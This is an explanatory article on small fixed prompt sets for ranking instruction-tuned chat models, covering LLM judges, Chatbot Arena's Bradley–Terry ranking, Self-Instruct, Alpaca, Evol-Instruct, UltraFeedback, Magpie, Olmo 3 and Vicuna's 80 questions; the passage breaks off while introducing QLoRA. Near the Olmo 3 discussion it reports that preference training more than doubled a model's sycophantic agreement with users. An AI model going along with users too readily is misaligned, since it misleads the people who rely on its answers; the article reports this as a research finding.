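# Small Fixed Evaluation Sets for Comparing Instruction-Tuned Chat Models

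## What these test sets are and how they produce a ranking

A small fixed evaluation set is a list of open-ended prompts, usually between 80 and about 1,000, that researchers give to every chat model they want to compare. A strong language model then compares or scores the answers, and researchers combine its judgments into a ranking. The prompts resemble ordinary requests, such as writing a travel post about Hawaii, explaining inflation to a five-year-old or finding a bug. The practice spread in 2023, when new chat models came out almost weekly and academic groups needed a cheap way to tell them apart. The best-known sets are the Self-Instruct test set (252 instructions), Vicuna's questions and MT-Bench (80 each), AlpacaFarm and AlpacaEval (805) and Arena-Hard-Auto (500). Researchers have used scores on these sets to argue that one training method beats another, although a few hundred prompts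 are limited evidence for such a claim.

### From text predictor to chat model

Training starts with pretraining, in which a network learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, across a very large body of text. The resulting base model has learned a great deal but only continues text, so it may well follow a question with more questions.

Instruction tuning is further training on pairs of instructions and good responses, so that the model does what users ask. The usual technique is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which adjusts the model so that the given response becomes more probable, word by word. Many developers then add preference optimisation, which is training on pairs of answers, one marked as better. Two methods for this come up again and again:

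- PPO (proximal policy optimisation), in its usual form, needs a second model trained to predict which answer people would prefer. The chat model writes answers, and training moves it in small steps towards those that the second model scores highly.
- DPO (direct preference optimisation) drops the second model and directly raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one, measured against a frozen copy of the starting model.

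These later stages change how a model answers much more than what it knows, and conventional tests mostly measure knowledge. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gives a clear example. LLaMA-13B, a base model from Meta, scored 47.0 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. Alpaca-13B, the same model after instruction tuning at Stanford, scored 48.1. When GPT-4 graded their open-ended answers on a scale of ten, LLaMA got 2.61 and Alpaca got 4.53. Anyone who had used both models would have noticed the difference, but their MMLU scores were only 1.1 points apart.

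### Why open-ended answers are hard to mark

A program can mark a multiple-choice test by comparing each letter with an answer key, but there is no key for a question that asks for a travel post. Older automatic measures such as BLEU and ROUGE count how many words and phrases an answer shares with a reference text. Two excellent posts about Hawaii may share very few, and Zheng and colleagues call such measures ineffective for these questions.

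One of their examples shows that a marker can reach a sensible verdict and still miss an error. The user asks what happens when the US central bank buys bonds, then asks for three examples of how this affects daily life. LLaMA-13B repeats its line about the money supply. Vicuna-13B, a chat model built on LLaMA, gives three examples and explains them. GPT-4 prefers Vicuna's answer, as most readers would, and calls it accurate. But one of the three examples says that bond buying pushes mortgage rates up, when it normally pushes them down.

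The obvious remedy is to have people rate the answers. Researchers still check other methods against human ratings, but collecting them is slow. In *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), graduate students who compared pairs of answers and checked the facts took three to five minutes per comparison. At four minutes each, one person would need about 54 hours to compare a new model with an older one on 805 prompts, and a group trying ten variants of a training method would need ten times that. One rater per comparison is hardly enough either, since two of these students agreed on only 79% of comparisons for one pair of models and 90% for another, and some prompts have no right answer.

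### The common procedure

Using a language model as the judge removes most of that labour. The details differ from set to set, but the procedure is roughly this:

1. The researchers fix a list of prompts and keep it the same for every model.
2. Each model writes one answer to each prompt.
3. The judge, which in most of the early work was GPT-4, receives the prompt, one or two answers and written instructions on what counts as good. It returns a verdict, often with a short explanation.
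4. The researchers average the verdicts into one number per model, either a mean score or a win rate.
5. They sort the models by that number.

A win rate is the percentage of prompts on which the judge prefers the tested model's answer to the baseline model's. The baseline is the one model that every other model is compared with. If the judge prefers the tested model's answer on 443 of 805 prompts, that model's win rate is 55%. A win rate means little unless the reader also knows the baseline and the judge.

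A full run costs little enough to repeat after every change in training, which explains much of its appeal. Researchers usually test whether the verdicts can be trusted by measuring agreement, the share of comparisons on which two raters pick the same answer. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human experts about as often as the experts agreed with each other, though it also had systematic faults, such as favoring longer answers and whichever answer came first.

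### Three ways to question a judge

Zheng and colleagues distinguish three formats, and much of the later literature keeps to them.

In **pairwise comparison**, the judge receives two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one or declares a tie. This method makes small differences easiest to see, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models, so 50 models make 1,225 pairs. Comparing every model with a single baseline avoids this growth, but then the tested models are never compared directly with each other. If two strong models both beat an old baseline nearly every time, their win rates provide almost no evidence of which is better.

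In **single-answer scoring**, the judge marks one answer at a time, say from 1 to 10. The work grows only in proportion to the number of models, and no baseline is needed. But the marks are coarse, so two rather different answers can both get an 8. Zheng and colleagues also expected a change of judge to shift absolute marks more than pairwise verdicts.

People have a similar problem with absolute standards. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed 1.26 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where the public compares anonymous models' answers. They kept only votes on pairs of models that had not changed between May 2023 and August 2024. The share of votes calling both answers bad rose by 1.7 percentage points a month. Among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend in 2024, when most of the votes were cast.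 Voters had become stricter without changing which models they preferred, which is a good argument for pairwise comparison when results from different periods have to be compared.

**Scoring against a reference answer** also gives the judge a reference solution. It suits mathematics and other questions with a definite answer, where a judge can otherwise accept a wrong answer that is stated confidently. Zheng and colleagues first had GPT-4 solve each problem separately, then supplied that solution as the reference. This format can be combined with either of the other two, but it helps little with the travel post.

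### Chatbot Arena as the yardstick

To check whether a fixed prompt set ranks models sensibly, researchers usually compare its ranking with that of Chatbot Arena, which a group of university researchers called LMSYS opened in the spring of 2023. A visitor types any prompt, receives answers from two anonymous models side by side, and votes for one of them, for a tie or for "both are bad". The site shows the models' names only after the vote. Chiang and colleagues describe it as a live test of human preference, whereas MT-Bench and AlpacaEval are static. The prompts in these two sets stay the same, so they can leak into training data, and a language model judges the answers in place of a human.

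LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) presented the first leaderboard, which ranked nine models using 4,700 votes and put LMSYS's own Vicuna-13B first. The project became a company in April 2025 and took the name Arena in January 2026, and by June 2026 it counted more than 82 million votes. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google routinely cite Arena's rankings when they launch models, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026). Arena makes money by selling evaluations to model developers and other companies, so it ranks some of its own customers.

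A single vote settles one pair on one prompt. To get from votes to a ranking, the site uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 that gives each competitor one score. If model A has score *a* and model B has score *b*, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(*b* − *a*))

Two models with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning a vote. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring model a 73% chance, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. A computer searches for the scores that make the recorded votes most probable, counting a tie as half a win for each model. Two models that were never compared directly can still be ranked through the opponents they have in common. Only differences between scores matter, so the site fixes one model's score and rescales the numbers to resemble chess ratings.

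LMSYS started with Elo, the chess rating system, in which a 100-point lead means an expected win rate of 64%. On the first leaderboard, Vicuna-13B led the second-placed model by 87 points, which means an expected win rate of about 62% against it. Elo adjusts ratings after every game, so the final ratings depend on the order of the votes. Chiang and colleagues switched to Bradley–Terry, which fits all the votes at once and gives better statistical estimates.

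The human votes used as a yardstick are imperfect. When Chiang and colleagues had experts re-judge a sample of battles, the experts agreed with the original voters 73% to 83% of the time. The voters sometimes missed factual errors, and they gave the stronger model a smaller lead than the experts did. Chiang and colleagues also expected the voters to be mostly hobbyists and researchers, whose prompts may differ from those of other users, such as staff in an insurance office.

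Very few votes can decide which model ranks first. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, searched 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes for the most influential ones and found that removing two changed which model came first. Both votes recorded losses by a version of GPT-4 to models ranked below fortieth. The researchers were looking for the worst case, and the top two models were both versions of GPT-4 with nearly equal scores, so the result does not discredit the whole table. It is, however, a reason not to make much of the difference between first and second place. Since November 2025, Arena has shown a range of possible ranks beside each model's position.

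Arena's policy as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, lets developers privately test several unreleased model variants under code names. A developer that releases only the highest-scoring variant will tend to release one whose score was partly luck. Arena marks the score as preliminary until it has collected enough new votes after release, which should remove some of that luck. Chatbot Arena can still serve as a yardstick, but a fixed prompt set that matched it perfectly would also match its quirks.

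### Measuring how well two rankings match

The usual measure of the match is Spearman's rank correlation. One ranks the same *m* models on both tests, takes the difference *d* between each model's two ranks, and computes

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ*d*² / (*m*(*m*² − 1))

Spearman's rank correlation, in the form that assumes no ties, is 1 for identical orders, −1 for exactly reversed orders, and near 0 for unrelated orders. If two orders differ only by a swap of two neighbours, the correlation is 0.9 with five models and 0.998 with twenty, even if the swapped models are the top two and the only ones the reader cares about.

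The choice of models matters at least as much as the test. Zheng and colleagues list MMLU and MT-Bench scores for ten models, and the two rankings correlate at 0.68. But GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 come first and second on both tests, which was predictable in 2023. Without them, the correlation among the remaining eight models, all from the LLaMA family, drops to 0.38. A benchmark can therefore correlate well with another because it separates strong models from weak ones, and still be a poor way to choose between two similar models, which is what researchers often want it for.

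### How much a few hundred prompts can settle

Chance also limits what a small set can show. With *n* prompts and a win rate of *p*, the standard error, which is the typical distance between the measured win rate and the one that an endless supply of similar prompts would give, is

√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

The standard error is largest at *p* = 0.5, when two models are evenly matched. The measured value falls within two standard errors of the true value about 95% of the time.

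| Prompts | Standard error at *p* = 0.5 | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 5.6 points | ±11.0 points |
| 252 | 3.1 points | ±6.2 points |
| 500 | 2.2 points | ±4.4 points |
| 805 | 1.8 points | ±3.5 points |

A model that wins 58% of the time against the baseline on 80 prompts may be no better than the baseline, but the same result on 805 prompts would be hard to put down to luck. Halving the sampling error takes four times as many prompts.

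The formula also understates the uncertainty in these test sets' results. It assumes that the prompts are a random sample of the requests one cares about, but people wrote or picked many of them by hand. It counts only the variation from sampling prompts, although rerunning the same judge or changing the baseline can also change the results. It also leaves out systematic error. If a judge scores long answers too highly, increasing the set from 80 prompts to 80,000 won't remove the wordier model's advantage, and will only make the wrong result look more certain.

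## Self-Instruct and Alpaca: training data written by a model, and a test of 252 instructions

Instruction tuning takes tens of thousands of requests with good answers, and in 2022 few academic groups could pay people to write that many. Existing public collections mostly contained rephrased standard research tasks, such as deciding whether a film review is positive. In *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) had a language model write almost all of the examples instead. They also wrote a small test by hand to check whether the method worked.

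### Growing 52,000 instructions from 175

The model was GPT-3, a large base model from OpenAI. The researchers and their labmates wrote 175 seed tasks, each with one instruction and one worked example, and put them into a pool. They then ran these steps over and over:

1. A program draws eight instructions from the pool, six of them human-written and two that GPT-3 wrote in earlier rounds, which adds variety. The prompt asks for a series of tasks, lists the eight as Task 1 to Task 8, and breaks off after "Task 9:". GPT-3 continues the list.
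2. GPT-3 labels each new instruction as a classification task or not. A classification task is one with a small set of possible answers, such as "positive" and "negative". The prompt includes 31 labelled examples.
3. GPT-3 writes examples for each instruction, consisting of an input (if the task needs one) and an output. For most tasks it writes the input first. That order gave lopsided data for classification: when the task was to spot grammatical errors, GPT-3 usually wrote correct sentences. So for these tasks it first lists the possible labels, then writes an input to fit each one.
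4. A program filters the results. It keeps a new instruction only if its ROUGE-L similarity to every instruction already in the pool is below 0.7. It also drops instructions with words such as "image" or "graph", duplicate examples, and examples that give different outputs for the same input. The surviving tasks join the pool.

ROUGE-L measures how much wording two texts share. It looks for the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If the texts have *m* and *n* words and the shared series has *L*, the usual score is

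ROUGE-L = 2*L* / (*m* + *n*)

Suppose the pool contains "Write a short poem about the sea". The new instruction "Write a funny poem about the sea" shares six of its seven words and scores 12/14 = 0.86, so the filter drops it. "Write a short story about a dragon" shares four words and scores 0.57, so the filter keeps it. The filter also keeps "Compose some verses on the ocean", which asks for nearly the same thing as the instruction in the pool but scores only 0.15 because the score measures only shared wording.

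The loop produced 52,445 instructions with 82,439 examples, for about $600 in fees to OpenAI. The outputs averaged only 19 words.

### Why data that was half wrong still helped

One of the researchers checked 200 of the instructions, with one example each, and judged that 92% described a valid task, 79% had a suitable input and 58% had a correct output. Only 54% passed all three checks. In one of the failures, GPT-3 answered "What is your salary?" with a few lines of Python. The marking was, if anything, generous, because the examples that passed include directions for tying shoelaces that end with wrapping the lace around the shoe several times and tucking in the loose end.

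Fine-tuning GPT-3 on this material nevertheless improved it greatly. Wang and colleagues tested it on 119 tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions, a collection of standard language tasks, with 100 examples per task. They used ROUGE-L to score the answers against reference answers, here on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-3, base model | 6.8 |
| GPT-3 tuned on T0's data, an earlier human-made collection | 37.9 |
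| GPT-3 tuned on its own Self-Instruct data | 39.9 |
| InstructGPT-001, OpenAI's own instruction-tuned GPT-3 | 40.8 |
| GPT-3 tuned on training tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions | 49.5 |
| GPT-3 tuned on Self-Instruct data and those training tasks | 51.6 |

GPT-3 is unlikely to have learned new facts from its own writing. It needed to learn the form of an answer. The base model usually produced irrelevant, repetitive text and did not stop at the right point, which greatly lowers ROUGE-L scores. The model could learn to reply to a request and then stop even from examples with wrong answers.

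Two other results fit this explanation. T5-LM, a base model with about a sixteenth as many parameters, scored 25.7 on the same test, so GPT-3's 6.8 probably reflects rambling more than a lack of knowledge. The gains on this test also levelled off after a few hundred instructions, which is little material for learning anything but a format. But the errors did hurt performance. When the researchers kept the instructions and inputs but had text-davinci-003, a newer and better OpenAI model, rewrite all the outputs, GPT-3 tuned on the new data did 10% better in human ratings.

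### The 252 instructions

Those human ratings came from a second test. Super-NaturalInstructions leans towards classification, which few people use a chat program for. So some of the researchers listed areas where people might use a language model, such as email, social media, entertainment and programming, and wrote 252 instructions with a reference answer for each. One instruction is to give tips on staying calm during a class presentation, and another is to translate a sentence from formal logic into English.

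Two of the people who had written the instructions rated the answers, because ordinary crowdworkers could not have judged many of them. They saw the answers in random order without the models' names, next to the reference answer, and gave one of four grades:

- A for a valid and satisfying answer
- B for an acceptable answer with minor flaws
- C for a relevant answer with significant errors
- D for an irrelevant or invalid answer

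The tips on class presentations got an A. Another instruction was to create alliteration by using synonyms in the sentence "David wears a hat everyday". The reference answer was "David dons a derby daily", but the tuned GPT-3 only changed "everyday" to "every day" and got a D.

The base GPT-3 failed on almost all the instructions. The version tuned on Self-Instruct data clearly beat the versions tuned on human-made public collections, including the one tuned on Super-NaturalInstructions training tasks, which had beaten it on Super-NaturalInstructions itself. Counting ratings of A and B as acceptable, the Self-Instruct version came 5% behind InstructGPT-001. The later InstructGPT-002 and 003 did better than both.

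Five per cent of 252 is about 13 prompts, so the order of the two models could be partly luck. The raters had also developed the method, although hiding the models' names should have limited any favouritism. They agreed fairly well, with a Cohen's kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement) of 0.58 on the four grades and 0.75 on the simpler question of whether an answer was acceptable. A subtler weakness is that people from one laboratory wrote both the seeds and the test. They say they wrote the seeds without reference to the test, but the average seed was closer in wording to its nearest test instruction (0.34 on ROUGE-L) than to its nearest neighbour in Super-NaturalInstructions (0.21). Even so, these weaknesses are unlikely to explain the large gap over the other public data. AlpacaFarm later included the 252 instructions in its own set.

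### Alpaca takes the answers from a stronger model

In Self-Instruct, the same model wrote the data and learned from it. *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) used two models. It started from the same 175 seeds but had text-davinci-003 write the instructions and answers, using a simplified version of the loop, and then trained the much smaller LLaMA-7B on them. Training a model on a stronger model's outputs is a form of distillation, and here it let LLaMA-7B copy answers that it could not have written itself.

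The 52,000 examples cost less than $500. Training took three hours on eight graphics processors and cost less than $100. Any university group could afford that, and many soon did something similar.

The five student authors compared Alpaca with text-davinci-003 on the Self-Instruct test inputs, without knowing which model wrote which answer. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and lost 89. This is a striking result for a model of that size, but with 179 decided comparisons the 95% margin of error on its win rate is about 7.5 percentage points either way, and most of the tasks were short and everyday. Taori and colleagues warned that the evaluation was limited in scale and diversity. They also found that Alpaca made up facts more often than text-davinci-003. When asked for the capital of Tanzania, for example, it named Dar es Salaam, which stopped being the capital decades ago.

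Alpaca also learned its style from text-davinci-003, which wrote short answers, so Alpaca's answers were shorter than ChatGPT's. Vicuna's developers instead trained their model on about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had posted on the website ShareGPT. OpenAI's terms of use forbade using its outputs to develop competing models, which is one reason Stanford restricted Alpaca to academic research.

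### Rewriting instructions to make them harder

Most of Alpaca's instructions were easy, and so were most of the requests on ShareGPT. *WizardLM* (2023) introduced Evol-Instruct, a method that changes the difficulty of the instructions. It starts with Alpaca's 52,000 and sends each one through four rounds of rewriting by ChatGPT. In each round a program picks one of six operations at random. Five of them make the instruction harder:

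- adding a constraint
- deepening the question
- replacing general terms with specific ones
- requiring more steps of reasoning
- adding complicated input, such as a table or code

The sixth operation produces a new, rarer instruction in the same field. The rewriting prompt limits the rewrite to being "a bit harder" and 10 to 20 words longer, because training on only extremely complex instructions would make the model worse in general use. ChatGPT then answers the new instruction.

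The program discards a rewrite if ChatGPT judges that it adds nothing, if it copies phrases from the rewriting prompt, or if its answer is under 80 words and contains "sorry", a sign that ChatGPT had trouble answering. The last rule probably also removes most polite refusals, leaving few examples of them for a model trained on the data.

This produced 250,000 instructions. For a fair comparison with Vicuna, the researchers trained LLaMA-7B on 70,000 of them, and human raters preferred it to Vicuna-7B by 12.4 percentage points on a new test of 218 instructions. On Vicuna's own 80 questions, the lead was 3.8 points, or about three questions. The new test contained many more hard instructions, the kind Evol-Instruct produces. It may reflect users' needs more fairly, or it may favor the method, and the two scores are not enough to tell which.

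Later work automated the rewriting further. In *Automatic Instruction Evolving for Large Language Models* (2024), the model that rewrites an instruction also lists ways to make it harder and plans the rewrite, replacing the hand-written operations. *Smaller Language Models Are Better Instruction Evolvers* (2024) argues that this job does not need the largest models. It also covers a method in which a model writes a short program to check whether an answer followed the instruction, and writes test cases for that program.

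### Collecting several answers and having a model rate them

Self-Instruct, Alpaca and Evol-Instruct supply one answer per instruction, which is too few for preference optimisation. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) built UltraFeedback, the data set that much of the later research used.

UltraFeedback contains 63,967 instructions from six existing collections. Ten thousand came from Evol-Instruct, so some of them probably go back, through Alpaca, to the 175 seeds. Four models, picked at random from a pool of 17, answered each instruction. The pool ranged from GPT-4 to small open models and deliberately included several sizes of the same model family. Models in a family write in a similar style, so the same style appears in both good and bad answers, and a model trained on them is less likely to mistake style for quality.

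GPT-4 then scored every answer from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. It followed a written standard for each score, scored all four answers together to keep the scores consistent, and had to explain its scores. It also wrote a separate critique of each answer.

Researchers usually turn four scored answers into a training pair by labeling the top-scoring one "chosen" and a random one of the other three "rejected", as *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) describes. A variant, called on-policy data, uses two answers from the model being trained, so that model learns from its own mistakes instead of other models'. A small ranking model chooses between the two answers.

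The verdicts seem to matter more than the quality of the answers. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) compared three subsets of UltraFeedback, with answers from the strongest, middling and weakest models in the pool, and found little difference in the results. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) suggests that contrast between answers matters. Training on pairs from a pool of 30 models raised the mean benchmark score by 0.112, compared with 0.017 for the 15 largest models alone and 0.073 for the 15 smallest. If all the answers are good, there is less to learn from choosing between them. GPT-4's preferences are therefore a large part of what models learn from UltraFeedback, and GPT-4 also judged most of the tests researchers then used to compare those models.

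### Getting the instructions out of a chat model

A chat model's input follows a fixed template, with one marker before the user's message and another before the assistant's reply. In *Magpie*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) gave Meta's Llama-3-Instruct models only the first marker. Because the models predict what comes next, they wrote a plausible user message. The researchers then put that message into the full template and had the same model answer it.

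Magpie therefore needs no seed tasks and no carefully worded prompt. The instructions reflect what the model learned about users during training, and more than half of those from the larger model were requests for information. A thousand examples cost $0.12 with the 8-billion-parameter model and $1.10 with the 70-billion-parameter one, compared with nearly $10 for Alpaca.

Xu and colleagues trained the base model Llama-3-8B separately on Magpie data and on older collections. The table shows three of their measures. The AlpacaEval 2 figure is a length-controlled win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, an estimate of how often the model would win if its answers were as long as GPT-4 Turbo's. The Arena-Hard figure is a win rate against an older GPT-4, without length control. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems with known answers.

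| Training data | Examples | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Instruct method, using Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 100,000 | 7.2 | 4.0 | – |
| Evol-Instruct | 143,000 | 8.5 | 5.1 | 42.9 |
| ShareGPT | 112,000 | 9.7 | 6.5 | 48.7 |
| Magpie, using Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 300,000 | 22.7 | 14.9 | 52.2 |
| Magpie, using Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 300,000 | 25.1 | 18.9 | 47.9 |
| Meta's own training (Llama-3-8B-Instruct) | over 10 million | 22.9 | 20.6 | 71.7 |

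Newer models wrote Magpie's answers, which must explain part of its lead over Evol-Instruct and ShareGPT. That cannot explain its lead over the Self-Instruct data in the first row, because the same 8-billion-parameter model produced both datasets. The Magpie set was three times as large, but in the original Self-Instruct experiments, human ratings had almost stopped improving after 16,000 instructions. The kind of instruction probably made much of the difference.

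The data from the 70-billion-parameter model more than doubled ShareGPT's score on AlpacaEval 2 but did no better on mathematics (last column). Xu and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of reasoning problems, and adding 150,000 examples of mathematics, code and reasoning raised the GSM8K score to 63.1.

They also made preference pairs by sampling five answers from the model and keeping the ones that a reward model scored highest and lowest. After DPO on these pairs, the 8-billion-parameter model had a 50.1% win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2, which is a draw. On Arena-Hard, its win rate against the older GPT-4 was only 35.7%. The AlpacaEval 2 result alone would have suggested that a very small model had caught up with OpenAI's best.

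### Practice in 2025 and 2026

*Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes in unusual detail a modern method for making training data. Many of the prompts come from real users, in a collection of chat logs called WildChat. The developers replaced the original answers by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with answers by GPT-4.1. They sampled up to 16 answers to each programming problem and kept those that passed tests, and for instructions with precise constraints they kept only answers that a program had verified. Self-Instruct's 2022 pipeline filtered out repeated wording but had no way to check correctness, and 42% of its outputs were wrong.

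The choice of training prompts affects some test scores far more than others. In a trial on an earlier Olmo model, adding WildChat to the training mix raised the AlpacaEval score from 5.8 to 19.2, while the average over eight tests rose only from 29.0 to 30.9. Adding mathematics data doubled the score on a mathematics test and slightly lowered the AlpacaEval score.

Preference data has also become cheaper. The recipe for Tülu 3, an earlier model from the same institute, used GPT-4o to score strong models' answers to 271,000 prompts, which cost about $10,000. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) skipped this scoring in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*. They always labelled the answer from a 3-billion-parameter model "chosen" and the answer from a 1.5-billion-parameter model in the same family "rejected". An 8-billion-parameter model trained on these pairs matched Tülu 3 across 11 benchmarks,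 even though neither of the smaller models was stronger than it.

A toy experiment by the same group shows how this can work. The model initially averaged 5.9 bold headings per answer. Fine-tuning it to imitate answers with three headings lowered the average to 4.4. Training it with DPO to prefer answers with three headings over answers with two raised the average to 81.1, with nearly every word a heading. Imitation moves a model towards the example, whereas DPO moves it in the direction of the difference between two examples and can take it far beyond both. A slight but consistent preference for longer answers in the training pairs could have the same effect on length. The Olmo 3 developers found that methods of making preference data often encourage wordiness, and they took steps to counter it.

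Olmo 3 uses both kinds of pair. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), the mix has 125,000 pairs that rely on the difference between a strong and a weak model, 125,000 that GPT-4.1 judged, and 10,000 from longer conversations. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the rate of sycophantic agreement (going along with the user too readily) more than doubled after DPO. Training on the GPT-judged pairs alone gave a lower rate than training on the strong-over-weak pairs alone, so dropping the judge may make a model more sycophantic, an effect the 11 benchmarks did not detect.

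Further imitation no longer helped the reasoning version of Olmo 3. Fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter development model further on answers from Qwen3-32B, a strong Chinese open model, lowered its average score from 70.3 to 64.5. Pairing the same answers with much worse ones from a tiny Qwen model and training with DPO raised the average to 72.9. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and is rewarded for good ones. Programs check mathematics, code and precise constraints, while a language model still scores open-ended chat.

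The 32-billion-parameter reasoning model's scores changed differently from stage to stage depending on the test. AIME is a mathematics competition, and IFBench measures how well a model follows precise constraints.

| Stage | AlpacaEval 2 | AIME 2025 | IFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 69.1 | 66.2 | 37.0 |
| DPO | 78.6 | 70.7 | 34.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 74.2 | 72.5 | 47.6 |
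| Longer reinforcement learning | 69.1 | 78.1 | 68.1 |

By the end, the model's AlpacaEval 2 score was back where it had been before DPO, but the model had become much better at mathematics and at following precise instructions.

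## Vicuna's eighty questions and the claim of 90% of ChatGPT's quality

Alpaca's developers compared their model with OpenAI's by reading the answers themselves. At the end of March 2023, students and professors from five universities instead used GPT-4, which OpenAI had released two weeks earlier, to judge answers from Vicuna-13B, a chat model they had just trained. The title of LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023), the blog post announcing the model, claims "90%* ChatGPT Quality". The asterisk refers to a note describing the evaluation as "fun and non-scientific".

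### Training on shared conversations

Alpaca was trained on single requests, whereas many of the ShareGPT conversations used to train Vicuna had several turns. The developers started with about 70,000 conversations, removed inappropriate and low-quality ones, and split long ones into pieces that fit the model's input. They then fine-tuned LLaMA-13B to predict only ChatGPT's side of each conversation, using a modified version of Alpaca's training code. Training took a day on eight GPUs and cost about $300.

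Vicuna learned to write long answers from its training data. Zheng and colleagues report that answers in a later version of the data, with 125,000 conversations, averaged 373 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 65 in Alpaca's data. They also trained LLaMA-7B on only 3,000 conversations, about as much text as Alpaca's whole data set. On MT-Bench, LMSYS's later test, GPT-4 gave the resulting model 5.95 out of 10. A model trained on all the conversations, 77 times as much text, got 6.00, and Alpaca-7B got 4.54. On MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, the model trained on 3,000 conversations scored 37.3 and the one trained on all of them scored 47.1. So a few thousand good conversations were enough for a model to learn the style that GPT-4 rated highly, but not to get the best exam results. The 3,000 were all conversations with GPT-4, which may have helped because GPT-4 was also the judge.

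### The questions

LMSYS wanted new questions because strong chatbots already answered the Self-Instruct test set so well that people could hardly tell their answers apart. The team chose eight categories, had GPT-4 write questions, and selected ten per category. The copy on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models and data, includes these:

- How can I improve my time management skills?
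- How would you introduce yourself as a medieval knight at a royal banquet?
- What if the Beatles had never formed as a band?
- How many atoms are in a grain of salt?

The other categories are knowledge, common sense, writing (including the travel post about Hawaii), and a mixed group of seven programming tasks and three mathematics problems. The mathematics problems are school exercises, such as solving 3*x* + 10 = 5(*x* − 2). Almost no other question in the set has a single right answer, so a fluent, well-organised reply to most of them is hard to fault.

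OpenAI's models wrote Vicuna's training answers and the test questions, and they also served as its main rival and its judge. LMSYS noticed that GPT-4 was "not very good" at judging answers to programming and mathematics questions, which made up ten of the 80.

### Where the 92% comes from

For each question, GPT-4 received Vicuna's answer and one other model's answer in the same prompt. It gave each answer an overall mark from 1 to 10 based on helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail. LMSYS instructed GPT-4 to give both marks before explaining them, so the explanation could not influence the marks. LMSYS then added up each model's marks over the 80 questions, for a maximum of 800.

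| Opponent | Opponent's total | Vicuna's total | Vicuna's total as a share of the opponent's |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-13B | 513 | 694 | 135% |
| Alpaca-13B | 583 | 704 | 121% |
| Bard (Google) | 664 | 655.5 | 99% |
| ChatGPT | 693 | 638 | 92% |

The headline figure is 638 divided by 693, or 92%, which LMSYS rounded down to 90%. Per answer, Vicuna averaged 8.0 and ChatGPT 8.7.

This kind of percentage is hard to interpret because GPT-4 seldom gave very low marks. GPT-4 preferred Vicuna's answer to Alpaca's on more than 90% of the questions, yet Alpaca's total score was 83% of Vicuna's, which would mean 83% of Vicuna's quality by the same reasoning that gave Vicuna 92% of ChatGPT's. LLaMA, a base model that often fails to answer at all, scored 74% of Vicuna's total.

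Vicuna's own total is also unstable. The same 80 answers got 638 points when graded beside ChatGPT's and 704 when graded beside Alpaca's. This 66-point difference is larger than the 55-point gap between Vicuna and ChatGPT. Dividing 704 by ChatGPT's 693 would give 102%, and Vicuna would appear to be the better model.

GPT-4 evidently marked each answer partly by comparison with the one beside it, so a strong opponent generally lowered Vicuna's marks, although Vicuna got ten points fewer beside LLaMA than beside the better Alpaca. Marks given this way can only be compared within a pair. It is fair to compare 638 with 693, because GPT-4 gave those marks side by side, but there is no good way to choose one of Vicuna's four totals for a ranking.

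### Behind on most questions

LMSYS also reported that GPT-4 rated Vicuna's answer equal to or better than ChatGPT's on 45% of the questions, or 36 of the 80. ChatGPT did better on the other 44. Its total from the same scores was 55 points higher than Vicuna's, so it must have led by at least 1.25 points on average on those 44 questions.

GPT-4 judged Vicuna's answer as good as or better than ChatGPT's on 45% of the questions, so it preferred ChatGPT's more often than not. The 45% has a 95% margin of error of about 11 points either way, but it is easier to interpret than "92% of the quality", which could make readers think a user would hardly notice the difference.

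The verdict also depends on which answer comes first. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, had GPT-4 judge Vicuna and ChatGPT on the 80 questions in both orders. Vicuna won 51.3% of the comparisons when its answer came first and 23.8% when it came second. Swapping the answers changed the verdict on 37 questions, even though the prompt included an instruction to ignore the order. With ChatGPT as the judge, Vicuna's win rate was 2.5% in one order and 82.5% in the other.

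Three of the researchers then judged the 80 pairs themselves. GPT-4, shown each pair once with the two answers in random order, matched their majority verdict (win, tie or loss) 53% of the time. The researchers individually matched it 72% of the time, partly because each had a vote in it. When GPT-4 was made to write an explanation before giving scores, and the researchers averaged three runs in each order, its agreement with the majority rose to 62.5%.

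### Guanaco and 99.3%

Two months after Vicuna's release, *QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) used the same questions to support a bolder claim. QLoRA is a method for fine-tuning a large model with less memory. It compresses the model's weights to four bits each, freezes them, and trains a small set of added weights. For the 65-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, this cut the memory needed from more than 780 gigabytes to less than 48, so a single GPU could fine-tune the model in a day.

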